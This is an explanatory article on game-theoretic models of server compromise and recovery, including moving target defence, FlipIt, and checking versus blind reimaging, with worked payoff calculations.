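# What a defender can and cannot see about compromised servers: asymmetric information in attacker-defender security games

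## The server game and what each side sees

An attacker-defender security game is a mathematical model in which an attacker tries to take control of servers. The defender runs the servers and can take them back by wiping them and starting again from a clean copy. Researchers in network security and game theory use such models to study when a defender should act, given that every intervention has a downside and the defender seldom knows how far an intrusion has progressed. The attacker knows which servers it controls, while the defender has to infer this from scattered traces.

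Suppose the defender's sensors detected three attempts to break into a server in quick succession and have detected nothing since. The attacker may have failed all three times and given up. The third attempt may have succeeded, leaving the attacker no reason to try again. Or the attempts may be continuing undetected. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, single out this ambiguity as a serious difficulty in computing a good defence. Wiping the server would remove the doubt, but it would take a possibly healthy machine out of service.

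### Rules and payoffs

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Moving Target Defense* (Prakash and Wellman, 2015) models this situation as a game with ten servers and 1,000 time steps. The defender starts in control of all ten. At each step the attacker may probe any of the servers, and each probe is an attempt to take one over. A successful probe gives the attacker control of the server. A failed probe gives the attacker information that makes the next probe of that server more likely to succeed. The defender's only move is to reimage a server, which means wiping it and restoring it from a clean copy. Reimaging takes the server offline for seven steps, ends any control the attacker had, and erases the attacker's progress from failed probes.

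A server's state at any moment consists of who controls it, whether it is online, and how many probes it has taken since its last reimage. The attacker's footprint is the set of servers it holds and its progress on the others. Reimaging represents moving target defence, a family of techniques in which the defender keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Later researchers have adjusted the rules to suit their methods. Eghtesad and his co-authors, for instance, allow each player only one action per step.

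Both players want servers, but they may want them for different reasons, and the payoffs allow for this. At each step a player collects

u = w · f(share of servers online and under its control) + (1 − w) · f(that share plus the share offline)

Here f is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − θ)))

The threshold θ is the share of servers at which the payoff climbs fastest, and k sets how steep the climb is. (Eghtesad and colleagues print the curve without the "1 +", but the payoffs they report fit only the version with it.) The weight w reflects the player's aim. A defender with w = 1 cares about availability, so an offline server is worth nothing to it, while one with w = 0 cares about confidentiality and is content with an offline server because the attacker doesn't control it either. An attacker with w = 1 wants to control servers, while one with w = 0 wants disruption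 and gains as much from knocking a server offline as from capturing it.

A defender that cared only about confidentiality could keep all ten servers offline permanently, so Prakash and Wellman focused mostly on defenders that need their servers running.

Each probe reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount. Reimaging carries no fixed penalty for the defender, but it takes the server offline for seven steps. Eghtesad and colleagues set k = 5 and θ = 0.2, and matched a defender that wants availability against an attacker that wants disruption, with payoffs capped at 100. If neither player ever acts, the defender gets 98.2 and the attacker 26.9. (The attacker's payoff is above zero even though it controls no servers because, with so low a threshold, f(0) is already 0.27.) If the attacker stays idle while the defender reimages a random server every four steps, the defender's payoff falls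 only to 95.8, but the attacker's rises to 46.0 because reimaging causes some of the downtime the attacker wants.

### How probes add up

Write ρ for the number of probes a server has taken since its last reimage. As Eghtesad and colleagues set out the rules, the next probe succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−a(ρ+1))

where a, the learning constant, governs how fast failed probes improve the attacker's chances. Their baseline value is a = 0.05.

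To find the chance that a fresh server withstands n probes, multiply the chances that each of them fails. The first probe fails with probability e^(−a), the next with probability e^(−2a), and so on up to e^(−na). The exponents add up to −a(1 + 2 + … + n), which gives

P(server withstands n probes) = e^(−a·n(n+1)/2)

With a = 0.05 the numbers run as follows.

| Probe number n | Chance that this probe succeeds, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that a fresh server falls within n probes |
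|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 52.8% |
| 7 | 29.5% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 93.6% |

An attacker who probes a fresh server up to seven times thus captures it about three times in four. A capture takes about 5.6 probes on average, counting the successful one. This average is the sum of e^(−a·n(n+1)/2) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For small a, it is close to √(π/2a), so an attacker would have to learn about four times as fast to need half as many probes.

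The defender has to reimage servers, because otherwise it is likely to lose all ten early in the 1,000-step game. Against a defender that never reimages, an attacker limited to one probe per step would hold all ten servers after about 56 steps on average. If the attacker may probe every server at once, as the original rules permit, it has a slightly better than even chance of holding all ten after ten steps.

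One recent model leaves out the attacker's learning, which makes it easy to check how much of this comes from learning. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) studies a single server and prints the same formula, but its analysis gives every probe the same chance of success, 1 − e^(−a), regardless of earlier probes. With a = 0.05, the attacker needs about 20 probes on average, and seven probes capture the server only 30% of the time. The paper's conclusions about when to reimage concern an attacker that gains nothing from failed probes, so they need care when applied to one that learns from them.

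The last column of the table gives probabilities calculated from a fresh server, so its 25.9% for three probes is too high for a defender that has just noticed the third. Because each probe lowers the attacker's payoff, the attacker has no reason to probe a server it already controls. A third probe therefore implies that the first two failed. If the sensors have missed nothing, the chance that the server is now compromised is 13.9%. One of the defence rules that Eghtesad and colleagues test uses this reasoning and counts every observed probe except the latest as a failure. If no more probes follow, the chance that the server is compromised rises again, because the attacker is more likely to stop after a success.

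### Who sees what

The defender notices each probe of an online server with a fixed probability d, the probe detection rate. The miss rate is 1 − d. Prakash and Wellman ran versions of the game with d at 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The other observation rules are the same in every version.

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers are online | Always knows | Finds out by probing, or by losing a server it held |
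| Probes | Notices a fraction d | Knows all of its own |
| Whether a probe succeeded | Never sees | Sees at once |
| Reimages of servers the attacker holds | Knows | Sees at once |
| Reimages of servers the attacker does not hold | Knows | Does not see, unless it probes the server while it is offline |
| Progress since the last reimage | Estimates it from the probes it noticed | Knows how many probes it sent, but not whether a reimage has erased them |
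| Who controls each server | Is sure only from a reimage until the server comes back online | Always knows |

The attacker also lacks some information, since it may not see that the defender has reimaged a server and erased the progress from earlier probes. Suppose five probes against a server have failed. The attacker expects the sixth to succeed with probability 26%, but if the defender has meanwhile reimaged the server and brought it back online, the true probability is 4.9%. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore let the attacker track the time since it last probed each server, because its progress becomes less certain as time passes.

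The defender's blind spot is much worse than the attacker's, though. A mistaken attacker wastes some probes, but its first success restores its certainty. The defender can stay mistaken for hundreds of steps. Even reimaging a server teaches it little about the past, since under these rules a reimage does not reveal whether the attacker had been there, and the defender may never learn how many of its reimages were necessary.

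Wellman and Prakash (2014), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario (Preliminary Report)*, called this arrangement "asymmetric stealth". Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) had already studied a more extreme form, in which attacks on a single resource are covert but the defender's moves are visible, so an attacker can time its attacks by them. The attacker in the ten-server game sees less, because it learns immediately of a reimage only when the reimage takes a server from it.

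Attackers on real networks have a further handicap that the ten-server game omits. Tavafoghi and colleagues, in a chapter of Jajodia, Cybenko and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial and Uncertain Reasoning for Adaptive Cyber Defense*, describe attackers who know which machines they have captured but not the network's layout, facing defenders who know part of the layout but not which machines they have lost. The game has no layout to discover. Its ten servers are independent, so holding one does not help the attacker take another.

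### Strategy, belief and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does, given what it has observed so far. The defender can follow the rule "every four steps, reimage the server with the most observed probes," but not "reimage every server the attacker holds," because it does not know which servers those are. Prakash and Wellman compared 20 defender strategies and 12 attacker strategies, all about this simple, including doing nothing. One family of defender strategies covers the case of the three probes. These strategies reimage a server once its observed probes reach some number, or once a server that has taken at least one probe goes quiet for a set period. A player may also choose among several strategies at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

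The defender's belief about a server is the probability that the server is compromised, given everything the defender has observed so far. Datar and Dujardin let the defender's strategy depend on this number instead of the whole history. Some summary like this is hard to avoid, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly for any rule to list them. Eghtesad and colleagues use a different summary, with a defender that learns its strategy by trial and error using a neural network. This defender remembers, for each server, whether it is online (and if not, when it will return), how many probes the defender has noticed, and how long ago the last noticed probe and the last reimage happened.

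The defender's belief also depends on what it assumes about the attacker. The 13.9% above assumes that the attacker stops probing a server once it captures it, and would be wrong if the attacker kept probing as a decoy.

This dependence makes the problem a game. Cybenko and colleagues, in the opening chapter of the volume by Jajodia and colleagues, contrast it with a cloud server that degrades by itself, for instance because its software leaks memory. An operator with enough data on past failures can calculate the best restart schedule once, because memory leaks do not react to the schedule. An attacker may react. If the defender reimages at predictable times, an attacker who works this out can strike just after each reimage and stay as long as possible. Each side's best strategy therefore depends on the other's.

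An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The defender may still do badly at an equilibrium, and one game can have several. Whether a pair counts as an equilibrium also depends on which alternatives the researchers allowed. Eghtesad and colleagues point out that an equilibrium among a few simple rules may no longer be one once a player can pick a cleverer rule, and they built their learning method to search for such improvements.

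### Three kinds of ignorance

It is easy to run together several things that the defender does not know.

Ignorance of the opponent's moves means that probes go unnoticed. Better sensors reduce it, and at d = 1 it disappears.

A defender is ignorant of the state when it does not know which servers are compromised. Perfect probe detection does not remove this ignorance, because a successful probe looks the same to the defender as a failed one. Eghtesad and colleagues assume perfect detection (d = 1) in their baseline, and their defender still has to guess who controls each server. A defender that could reliably inspect servers for compromise would know the state even if it detected no probes, so spending on inspections provides different information from spending on probe sensors.

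A defender ignorant of the attacker's goals does not know whether the attacker wants to use the servers or knock them offline, or how much a probe costs it. This can matter as much as the other two kinds of ignorance, since frequent reimaging hurts an attacker that wants control and helps one that wants disruption. Each version of the ten-server game fixes both players' aims and costs, and the search for equilibria assumes that both players know them. Datar and Dujardin cite other work in which the defender is unsure what type of attacker it faces. In practice, this uncertainty can be hard to remove. Tavafoghi and colleagues observe that a defender may detect an attacker's action and still not be able to tell what the attacker wants.

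## Reimaging on a schedule when nothing can be seen

If the defender's sensors detect no probes, the defender can decide only how often and how regularly to reimage. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) proposes a game for this case, played over a single resource such as a server, a password or a cryptographic key.

The defender moves by reimaging the server, and the attacker moves by taking it over. Either player can move at any time, and every move succeeds at once. Whoever moved last holds the server. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns only who held the server just before each of their own moves. The results below are for defenders who ignore even this information and fix their schedule in advance.

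A player's benefit is the share of time it controls the server minus a penalty for its moves. The penalty is c_R for each reimage by the defender and c_A for each takeover by the attacker, both in units of time in control. If c_R = 0.2, a reimage is as bad for the defender as losing the server for a fifth of a time unit.

### What a fixed interval is worth

Suppose the defender reimages r_D times per unit of time and the attacker strikes r_A times, both at regular intervals, with r_D at least as large as r_A. Each picks its starting moment at random, so neither can predict the other's moves.

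The gap between two reimages lasts 1/r_D. The attacker strikes at most once in any gap, and the chance that it strikes in a given one is r_A/r_D. A strike is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so on average the attacker holds the server for half of it. The attacker's share of time is therefore r_A/(2r_D), and the defender's benefit is

1 − r_A/(2r_D) − c_R·r_D

The table applies this to c_R = 0.2 and r_A = 0.1, which means one attack every ten time units.

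| Time between reimages | Attacker's share of time | Spent on reimaging | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The best schedule is one reimage every two time units, for a benefit of 0.8. In general the best rate is r_D = √(r_A/(2c_R)), at which the defender loses as much to the attacker as it spends on reimaging. Because of the square root, the best rate only doubles when attacks become four times as frequent. Reimaging twice or half as often as the best rate lowers the benefit by only 0.05.

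If the attacker strikes more often than 1/(2c_R) (here, 2.5 times per unit of time), a reimage wins back less time than it costs, and the defender does best to stop reimaging. Researchers still build on this version of the game. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), for example, extends it to attackers with help from insiders.

### When the attacker responds

The attack rate of 0.1 was an assumption, and an attacker that can choose its rate may choose a different one. Suppose each takeover costs the attacker c_A = 0.5. If the defender reimages every two time units, a takeover gives the attacker one unit of control on average, twice what it costs, so the attacker should strike more often. Its best rate is 0.71 per unit of time. If the defender keeps the same schedule, the defender's benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.25.

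The equilibrium depends on whose moves are cheaper. If c_R is below c_A, van Dijk and colleagues prove that

r_D = 1/(2c_A) and r_A = c_R/(2c_A²)

The defender's benefit is then 1 − c_R/c_A and the attacker's is zero. In the example, the defender reimages once per time unit, the attacker strikes 0.4 times, and the defender's benefit is 0.6. If the defender has the higher cost, the roles are reversed and the defender gets zero. With equal costs, both get zero.

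The player with the cheaper moves can always move fast enough that the other only breaks even. It has no reason to move faster, because its opponent would leave and the extra moves would be wasted. If it moved slower, its opponent would profit and move more often. In the example, the attacker's benefit is zero because it spends everything it gains on takeovers, but it still holds the server 20% of the time, which would worry a defender concerned about stolen data.

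The defender can do better by binding itself to a reimaging rate that it announces in advance. If it commits to slightly more than one reimage per time unit, an attacker that cannot time its strikes expects a loss and stays away. This raises the defender's benefit from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. With equal costs, commitment raises the benefit from zero to nearly 0.5. The commitment must be binding because the defender would prefer to reimage less once the attacker stayed away, and the attacker would then return. Van Dijk and colleagues show that deterring the attacker is the defender's best announced policy if c_A is at least about 0.54 times c_R.

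### Regular or random intervals

The defender could also vary the gaps between reimages. In a renewal strategy, a player draws each gap independently from the same probability distribution. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that regular intervals beat every other renewal strategy with the same average rate if the opponent also plays a renewal or periodic strategy and gets no feedback.

For example, a defender could reimage every two time units, or leave gaps of one or three units, each with probability one half. The average gap is the same, but a strike at a random moment lands in a long gap three times out of four because long gaps take up more of the time. With the irregular gaps, the attacker keeps the server for 1.25 units on average, compared with 1 unit with regular gaps.

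The general proof uses the time since the last reimage. The defender holds the server if its last reimage is more recent than the attacker's last strike, so it wants this time to be as short as possible. For a given average rate of reimaging, regular intervals work best because the time since the last reimage never exceeds the average gap.

The most important alternative draws the gaps between reimages from an exponential distribution, so the chance of a reimage in the next moment is the same however long ago the last one was. In the worked example, switching to exponential gaps at the same average rate raises the attacker's share of time from 10% to 20% and lowers the defender's benefit from 0.80 to 0.70.

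The theorem assumes a fixed attacker schedule. An attacker that knows the distribution of the gaps may adapt to it, which can reverse the ranking. For instance, suppose both costs are 1 and the defender reimages 0.4 times per unit of time. The attacker's best rate is 0.45 against regular gaps and 0.29 against exponential ones, and the defender does slightly better with exponential gaps (0.057 against 0.047). Van Dijk and colleagues report that exponential play does better against such an attacker whenever c_A is less than twice c_R. Their formulas do not support this if the defender may also choose its rate. At equal costs, the best announced periodic schedule gives the defender nearly 0.5 and the best exponential one gives 0.13.

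Regular intervals fail badly against an attacker that learns the time of the last reimage whenever it moves. Once it has learned one reimage time, it can attack immediately after every later reimage. The defender then controls the server for almost no time, while its reimages still reduce its benefit. In the example with an interval of two units, the defender's benefit falls to −0.1 and the attacker's is 0.75.

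Exponential gaps take this advantage away. Knowing when the last reimage happened says nothing about when the next one will come, so van Dijk and colleagues can prove that the attacker's best response is to strike at regular intervals, or not at all, just as if it had learned nothing. The defender's benefit is then

1 − (r_A/r_D)·(1 − e^(−r_D/r_A)) − c_R·r_D

Exponential gaps also protect a defender that misjudges the attacker's costs. Suppose the defender believes that c_A is 0.5 and reimages twice per time unit, which would be just enough to deter an attacker that can time its strikes. If c_A is really 0.4, the attacker stays. With regular gaps the defender loses the server almost all of the time and its payoff is −0.4, whereas with exponential gaps it keeps the server 68% of the time and its payoff is 0.28.

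Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply this to passwords in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. Many organisations replace passwords every 90 days, but a thief can tell when a stolen password stops working and soon work out the schedule. Bowers and colleagues assume that an account is worth $2 a day and that a reset costs $17, based on one company's help desk. They take the thief's cost from black-market prices of $4 to $30 for a stolen email password. Under these assumptions, a fixed 90-day schedule has a negative benefit for the defender, while exponentially distributed gaps between resets always have a positive one. If a stolen password costs $4, the defender should reset every 289 days on average, but gains only about six cents a day. As the price rises from $18 to $20, the best average gap drops from about two months to ten days, because the defender can now afford to drive the thief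 away.

A further variant, delayed exponential play, adds a fixed waiting time after each reimage before the random part of the gap begins. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the attacker learns the defender is still in the waiting time, its best response is to wait until that time ends and then for a further fixed period. If the waiting time is already over, the attacker should wait only for the fixed period.

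Van Dijk and colleagues tested the delay experimentally by simulating games of 100,000 time units and searching for the best waiting time and rate. The delay increased the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%. With equal costs the benefit rose from 0.126 to 0.156, and with c_A at 1.25 times c_R it rose from 0.2 to 0.475. In the second case the defender drove the attacker out by reimaging every 9.6 time units on average instead of every 6.25.

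Nobody had proved which renewal strategy is best against an attacker with this feedback. Van Dijk and colleagues also conjectured that a defender could do better by using its own feedback, and later researchers used machine learning to look for such strategies. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *PoolFlip* (2025) provides a training environment with a range of opponents, but it gives the attacker and defender the same rewards and strategies, so it does not model the defender's disadvantage.

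### Driving the attacker out

An attacker that cannot time its strikes holds the server for an average of half the gap between reimages, so it loses money on average if the gap is shorter than 2c_A. An attacker that strikes just after each reimage holds the server for the whole gap, so the defender has to reimage twice as often, at intervals shorter than c_A, to make attacks unprofitable.

Bowers and colleagues illustrate this with a company that has 10,000 cryptographic keys. Replacing a key costs $1. A stolen key costs the company $200 a year but earns the thief only $4. A raid that captures all the keys costs the thief $10,000, so it takes three months to pay for itself. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, even a thief who knows the schedule has no reason to attack, and the company pays about $4 per key per year. If the thief cannot time raids,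 replacing the keys every six months is enough.

The result depends heavily on how much the thief values the keys. If a key were worth $40 a year to the thief, the company would have to replace it about every nine days, which would cost $40 a year. If it were worth $400, the company would have to replace it more than once a day and would spend twice as much as it could lose.

Deterrence generally gives the defender a positive benefit only if c_R is below c_A, or below 2c_A if the attacker cannot time its strikes. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend lowering c_R, for instance by running servers as virtual machines (simulated computers), which an operator can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. The defender can also raise c_A, for example by splitting a key across several servers so that an attacker has to capture all of them.

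In the ten-server game, a reimage takes a server offline for seven steps. A defender that counts those steps as lost control would benefit from deterring a well-informed attacker only if a takeover lowered that attacker's payoff by more than the value of seven steps of control. An attacker that wants disruption would stay however often the defender reimaged.

### Attacks that take time

FlipIt leaves out much of the server game. Takeovers never fail, so the attacker makes no gradual progress that a reimage could erase. A server is never offline, and no sensor produces a signal between moves. Van Dijk and colleagues mention moves that sometimes fail, and giving up some payoff to find out who held the resource, only as possible extensions. Every minute of control also has the same value, although a thief may copy everything it wants in the first few minutes.

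The protection from exponential gaps also depends on FlipIt's rule that an attacker learns of a reimage only when it next moves. In the ten-server game, the attacker notices at once when it loses a server. If it could also retake the server at once, it would keep control almost permanently, however irregular the gaps. Each reimage therefore protects the server only for as long as the next attack takes.

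Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, add this delay to FlipIt. Their attacker starts an attack whenever it loses the server, and the attack succeeds after a random time. If this time is exponentially distributed with an average of 1/λ, a defender that reimages at intervals of length T holds the server for a share

(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

of the time. If attacks take ten time units on average and the defender reimages every ten, it holds the server 63% of the time. With exponential gaps of the same average length the share would be only 50%. Random gaps no longer hide anything useful from this attacker, and the defender loses more in the long gaps than it gains in the short ones.

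*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for several servers. If the attacker sees all of the defender's moves and both players have limited resources, periodic defence and an attack with independently drawn timing are best responses to each other. FlipIt's warning against regular schedules therefore applies only to attackers that can exploit knowing when the next reimage will come, not to every attacker that can see reimages.

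Jones and colleagues also examine when an attacker should wait before attacking. If an attack is most likely to succeed at the start and its chances only decline from there, waiting never helps. Otherwise, the attacker may benefit from timing the attack so that it is likely to succeed just after a reimage, which makes a regular schedule vulnerable again. The ten-server game is an example of the second case because, with a learning constant of 0.05, a fresh server is most likely to be compromised at the fourth or fifth probe.

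Their model separates two effects that the ten-server game combines in a reimage. A "take" recovers the server but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact, while a "morph" also interrupts any attack in progress and makes the attacker start learning again. Jones and colleagues prove that frequent enough takes can make attacks unprofitable for a wide class of attack durations. In one example, a take costs 1, a morph costs 3, and an attacker that already knows the system needs ten time units on average to complete an attack. Takes every 5.5 units deter the attacker and give the defender a benefit of 0.82. If erasing the attacker's knowledge lengthens attacks to 100 units, morphs every 43 units are enough and the benefit rises to 0.93. If a morph lengthens attacks to only 20 units, the defender does better with takes alone. In a search over many costs and attack speeds, mixing the two moves never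 beat using only one.

### Several servers

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends FlipIt to several resources. It covers two extremes, one in which the attacker must hold every resource to control the system and one in which holding a single resource is enough.

If the attacker needs to control every server at once, the defender should reimage the servers independently. Reimaging any one server breaks the attacker's control, so spreading the reimages out interrupts the attacker more often. With three servers, suppose both players move on each server once per time unit on average, with exponentially distributed gaps between moves. An attacker that strikes all three together controls the system 25% of the time if the defender reimages them independently, and 50% if the defender reimages them all at once.

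If the attacker needs only one server, the defender should reimage all the servers together, because leaving even one under the attacker's control makes the other reimages useless. Against independent attacks at the same rates, the defender controls the system 25% of the time with joint reimages and 12.5% with independent ones. The ten-server game lies between these extremes because both players' payoffs rise gradually with the share of servers they control.

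Laszka and colleagues also looked for equilibria with two resources by letting each player in turn switch to its best response. In the vast majority of cases the strategies cycled, which suggests, but does not prove, that these games have no equilibrium. One likely reason is that the attacker abruptly stops attacking once the defender's rate passes a threshold. The defender then has a reason to slow down, which gives the attacker a reason to return.

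## When checking before reimaging is worth the cost

A defender that reimages on a fixed schedule mostly reimages healthy servers. In the example with c_R = 0.2 and r_A = 0.1, the best blind schedule reimages every two time units while the attacker strikes every ten, so four in five reimages are unnecessary. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) extends FlipIt by letting the defender check, at cost c_C, whether the attacker controls the server. The defender then reimages only if the check finds a compromise.

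Laszka and colleagues consider blind play a good model for passwords and cryptographic keys, which look the same whether or not a thief has copied them. A defender has more to inspect on a server. *PoolFlip* also includes a check, and its examples are scanning a machine and reviewing its logs.

### A check that never errs

In Pham and Cid's model both players act at regular intervals from random starting points. The defender checks r_D times per unit of time and reimages immediately if it finds a compromise. The attacker loses the server at the same moments as it would under blind reimaging at that rate, so each side's share of time stays the same and only the defender's costs change. If the defender checks at least as often as the attacker strikes, each strike leads to exactly one reimage. The defender's benefit is then

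1 − r_A/(2r_D) − c_C·r_D − c_R·r_A

If the attacker strikes more often than the defender checks, the defender finds a compromise at every check and incurs the cost of both the check and a reimage. The defender's benefit is then r_D/(2r_A) − (c_C + c_R)·r_D.

In the first case the best rate of checking is √(r_A/(2c_C)), which is the formula for blind reimaging with c_C in place of c_R. If a check costs 0.02, a tenth as much as a reimage, the defender should check every 0.63 time units. It loses about 0.03 to the attacker's time in control, 0.03 to checks and 0.02 to reimages, so its benefit is about 0.92, compared with 0.80 for blind reimaging.

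Pham and Cid prove that the choice between the two methods depends on the price of a check:

- If c_C is at most c_R/4, checking is at least as good as blind reimaging at every attack rate.
- If c_C is at least c_R, checking is never better.
- In between, checking is better only if r_A is at most 2(√c_R − √c_C)²/c_R².

The upper limit exists because a defender whose checks cost as much as reimages could reimage every time for the same money. In the middle range, the attacker's speed matters because a check saves money only when it finds the server healthy. If c_C = 0.1 in the example, checking is better against attackers that strike less than 0.86 times per unit of time. Faster attackers compromise the server so often that the defender should skip the check.

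The c_R/4 limit on the cost of a check comes from the highest attack rate at which defending is still worthwhile. A defender who reimages blindly gives up when the attack rate reaches 1/(2c_R), or 2.5 attacks per unit of time in the example. A defender who checks first gives up at the same rate if each check costs exactly c_R/4, and at a higher rate if checks cost less. With c_C = 0.02, that rate is 3.2 attacks per unit of time.

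Low-cost checks also reduce the cost of deterrence. Recovering the server slightly more than once per time unit deters an attacker with c_A = 0.5 that cannot time its strikes. A defender that commits to checking this often spends only 0.02 per time unit, because without attacks it never has to reimage. Its benefit is nearly 0.98, compared with nearly 0.80 from blind reimages. Pham and Cid point out that attackers can often check at very low cost too, for instance by reconnecting to a backdoor. If the attacker's checks are free, it notices each loss at once, and the defender has to check twice as often to deter it.

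If both players check before they move, the game has no equilibrium in which each checks at a fixed rate. A player can only retake what its opponent has taken, so its spending on takeovers stops rising once it checks more often than its opponent. This gives each player a reason to check more often than the other. Pham and Cid conclude that a defender in this position should track how often attacks occur and adjust its own rate.

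The defender also has to act promptly on what it finds. One ready-made strategy in *PoolFlip* checks at regular intervals but waits for the next scheduled slot to retake the server. In the worked example, this delay would lower the best benefit from 0.92 to about 0.87.

### A check that can miss a compromise

Real inspections can miss a compromise, so Pham and Cid assume that a check detects one with probability s, the check sensitivity. They also assume that a check never raises a false alarm, so the defender never reimages a healthy server, and that a missed compromise stays undetected, however often the defender checks, until the attacker next touches the server.

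If the defender checks at least as often as the attacker strikes, its benefit becomes

s·(1 − r_A/(2r_D)) − c_C·r_D − s·c_R·r_A

This is s times the benefit from a perfect check that costs c_C/s. A lower s therefore raises the effective cost of a check and also scales down the defender's gains. The table shows the best the defender can do in the example with c_C = 0.02.

| Check sensitivity s | Defender's benefit |
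|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |

Blind reimaging gives 0.80, so the check has to find about 88% of compromises to be worth using. A defender with a check at s = 0.8 would do better without it, even though the check costs a tenth as much as a reimage. Even a free check with s = 0.8 yields at most 0.78.

Pham and Cid prove that checking is at least as good as blind reimaging if both of the following hold:

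c_C ≤ s·c_R/4

r_A ≥ (1/(2c_R)) · min(1, [2(1 − s)/s]²)

With s = 0.8, the first condition allows a price of up to 0.04, which the example meets. The second requires at least 0.625 attacks per unit of time, but the example has only 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. At a price of 0.04, the minimum of 0.625 is exact, but at 0.02, checking becomes better than blind reimaging at about 0.3 attacks per unit of time. If s is below two thirds, the theorem applies only to attack rates at which blind reimaging is no longer worthwhile.

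An imperfect check does relatively better against frequent attacks, while a perfect but expensive check does better against rare ones. The difference comes from the assumption that after a missed compromise, the defender gets a new chance to notice it each time the attacker touches the server. An attacker who attacks rarely and escapes notice therefore keeps the server for a long time.

Most of the loss in the example comes from this assumption. If each check had an independent 80% chance of finding the compromise, a second or third check would usually catch what the first one missed, and the defender's benefit would be about 0.90. Which assumption is more realistic depends on why checks fail. A scanner that doesn't recognise the attacker's software will miss it every time, while an analyst who reads a random sample of the logs may find it on the next attempt. A defender deciding whether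 to buy a check should therefore consider both how often it misses a compromise and whether repeating it would produce the same miss.

The assumption can also favor the defender too much. Pham and Cid's attacker keeps striking on schedule even when it already holds the server, which gives the defender more chances to detect the compromise. If the attacker instead stopped probing once it held the server, as in the ten-server game, a defender that relied only on these checks would eventually miss a compromise and never recover the server.

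### Adding occasional blind reimages

An obvious remedy is to check often and sometimes reimage without checking, so that no compromise lasts indefinitely. Pham and Cid do not analyse this combination; their defender either checks before every reimage or never checks.

In the example with s = 0.8, the checks deal with four compromises in five, and the best interval between them is about 0.7 time units. The blind reimages only have to deal with the rest, so the defender can space them about 4.5 time units apart instead of two. Together they give an estimated benefit of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for checks alone and 0.80 for blind reimages alone. If the check found only half of all compromises, the combination would give about 0.81, hardly more than blind reimaging alone. A poor check is therefore no longer harmful when the defender keeps some blind reimages, but it adds little benefit.

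*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* (Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, 2010) describes a system built on this principle. The service runs on several servers and works as long as no more than a set number of them are compromised. The system restores every server on a schedule, which removes even dormant intrusions, and restores a server early if enough of the others report that it is compromised. If they only suspect it, the server waits for a reserved slot, so that false suspicions can't take too many healthy servers offline together.

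Reserving those slots slows the scheduled restorations. With four servers, of which one may be compromised and one may be under restoration at any time, a full round takes at least eight restoration times instead of four, so an unnoticed intrusion can last longer than it could under a purely scheduled system. The worked example has a similar trade-off, since the defender that adds checks also reimages less often without checking first.

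Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, also have the defender reimage a server both when alerts make a compromise likely enough and at fixed intervals regardless of alerts. They prove that the defender should demand stronger evidence for an early reimage as the scheduled one approaches, because cleaning a server now is worth less if the schedule will soon clean it.

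### Paying for a better check

A defender can often improve a check by spending more on it. Pham and Cid model this with

s = 1 − 1/(v·c_C + 1)

where v measures how much detection each unit of spending buys. A check that costs 1/v finds half of all compromises, one that costs 3/v finds three quarters, and one that costs 9/v finds 90%. A skilled team raises v and a complicated system lowers it.

With this formula, the condition c_C ≤ s·c_R/4 becomes c_C ≤ c_R/4 − 1/v. No positive c_C satisfies it unless v is greater than 4/c_R. Pham and Cid conclude that checking is rarely worthwhile below that level, because it costs the defender too much for the little it finds.

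With c_R = 0.2 the limit is v = 20, but v must be much higher when attacks are rare. At 0.1 attacks per unit of time, checking beats blind reimaging only if v is above about 200. At that value, the defender has to spend about 0.07 on each check, more than a third of the cost of a reimage, to find 93% of compromises. With v = 1,000, the best check costs 0.025, finds 96% of compromises and gives a benefit of about 0.87.

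Pham and Cid conclude that an organisation should hire good inspectors and also make its systems easier to inspect, for instance by removing redundant components. They expect checks to be least worthwhile in fast-growing organisations whose systems have outgrown their security teams.

They also consider a defender that makes the server harder to attack after each recovery. If the cost of an attack rises in proportion to spending on repairs, the defender should spend enough after the first successful attack to make a second one unprofitable. If each round of repairs can raise the attacker's cost only by a limited amount, perhaps because the defender learns of one weakness at a time, several attacks have to succeed before the attacker gives up.

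### Detectors and deterrence

The comparisons between checking and blind reimaging took the attack rate as given. People who know a firm monitors them may change their behaviour, so a detector's total value can be much higher or much lower than its value in finding intrusions.

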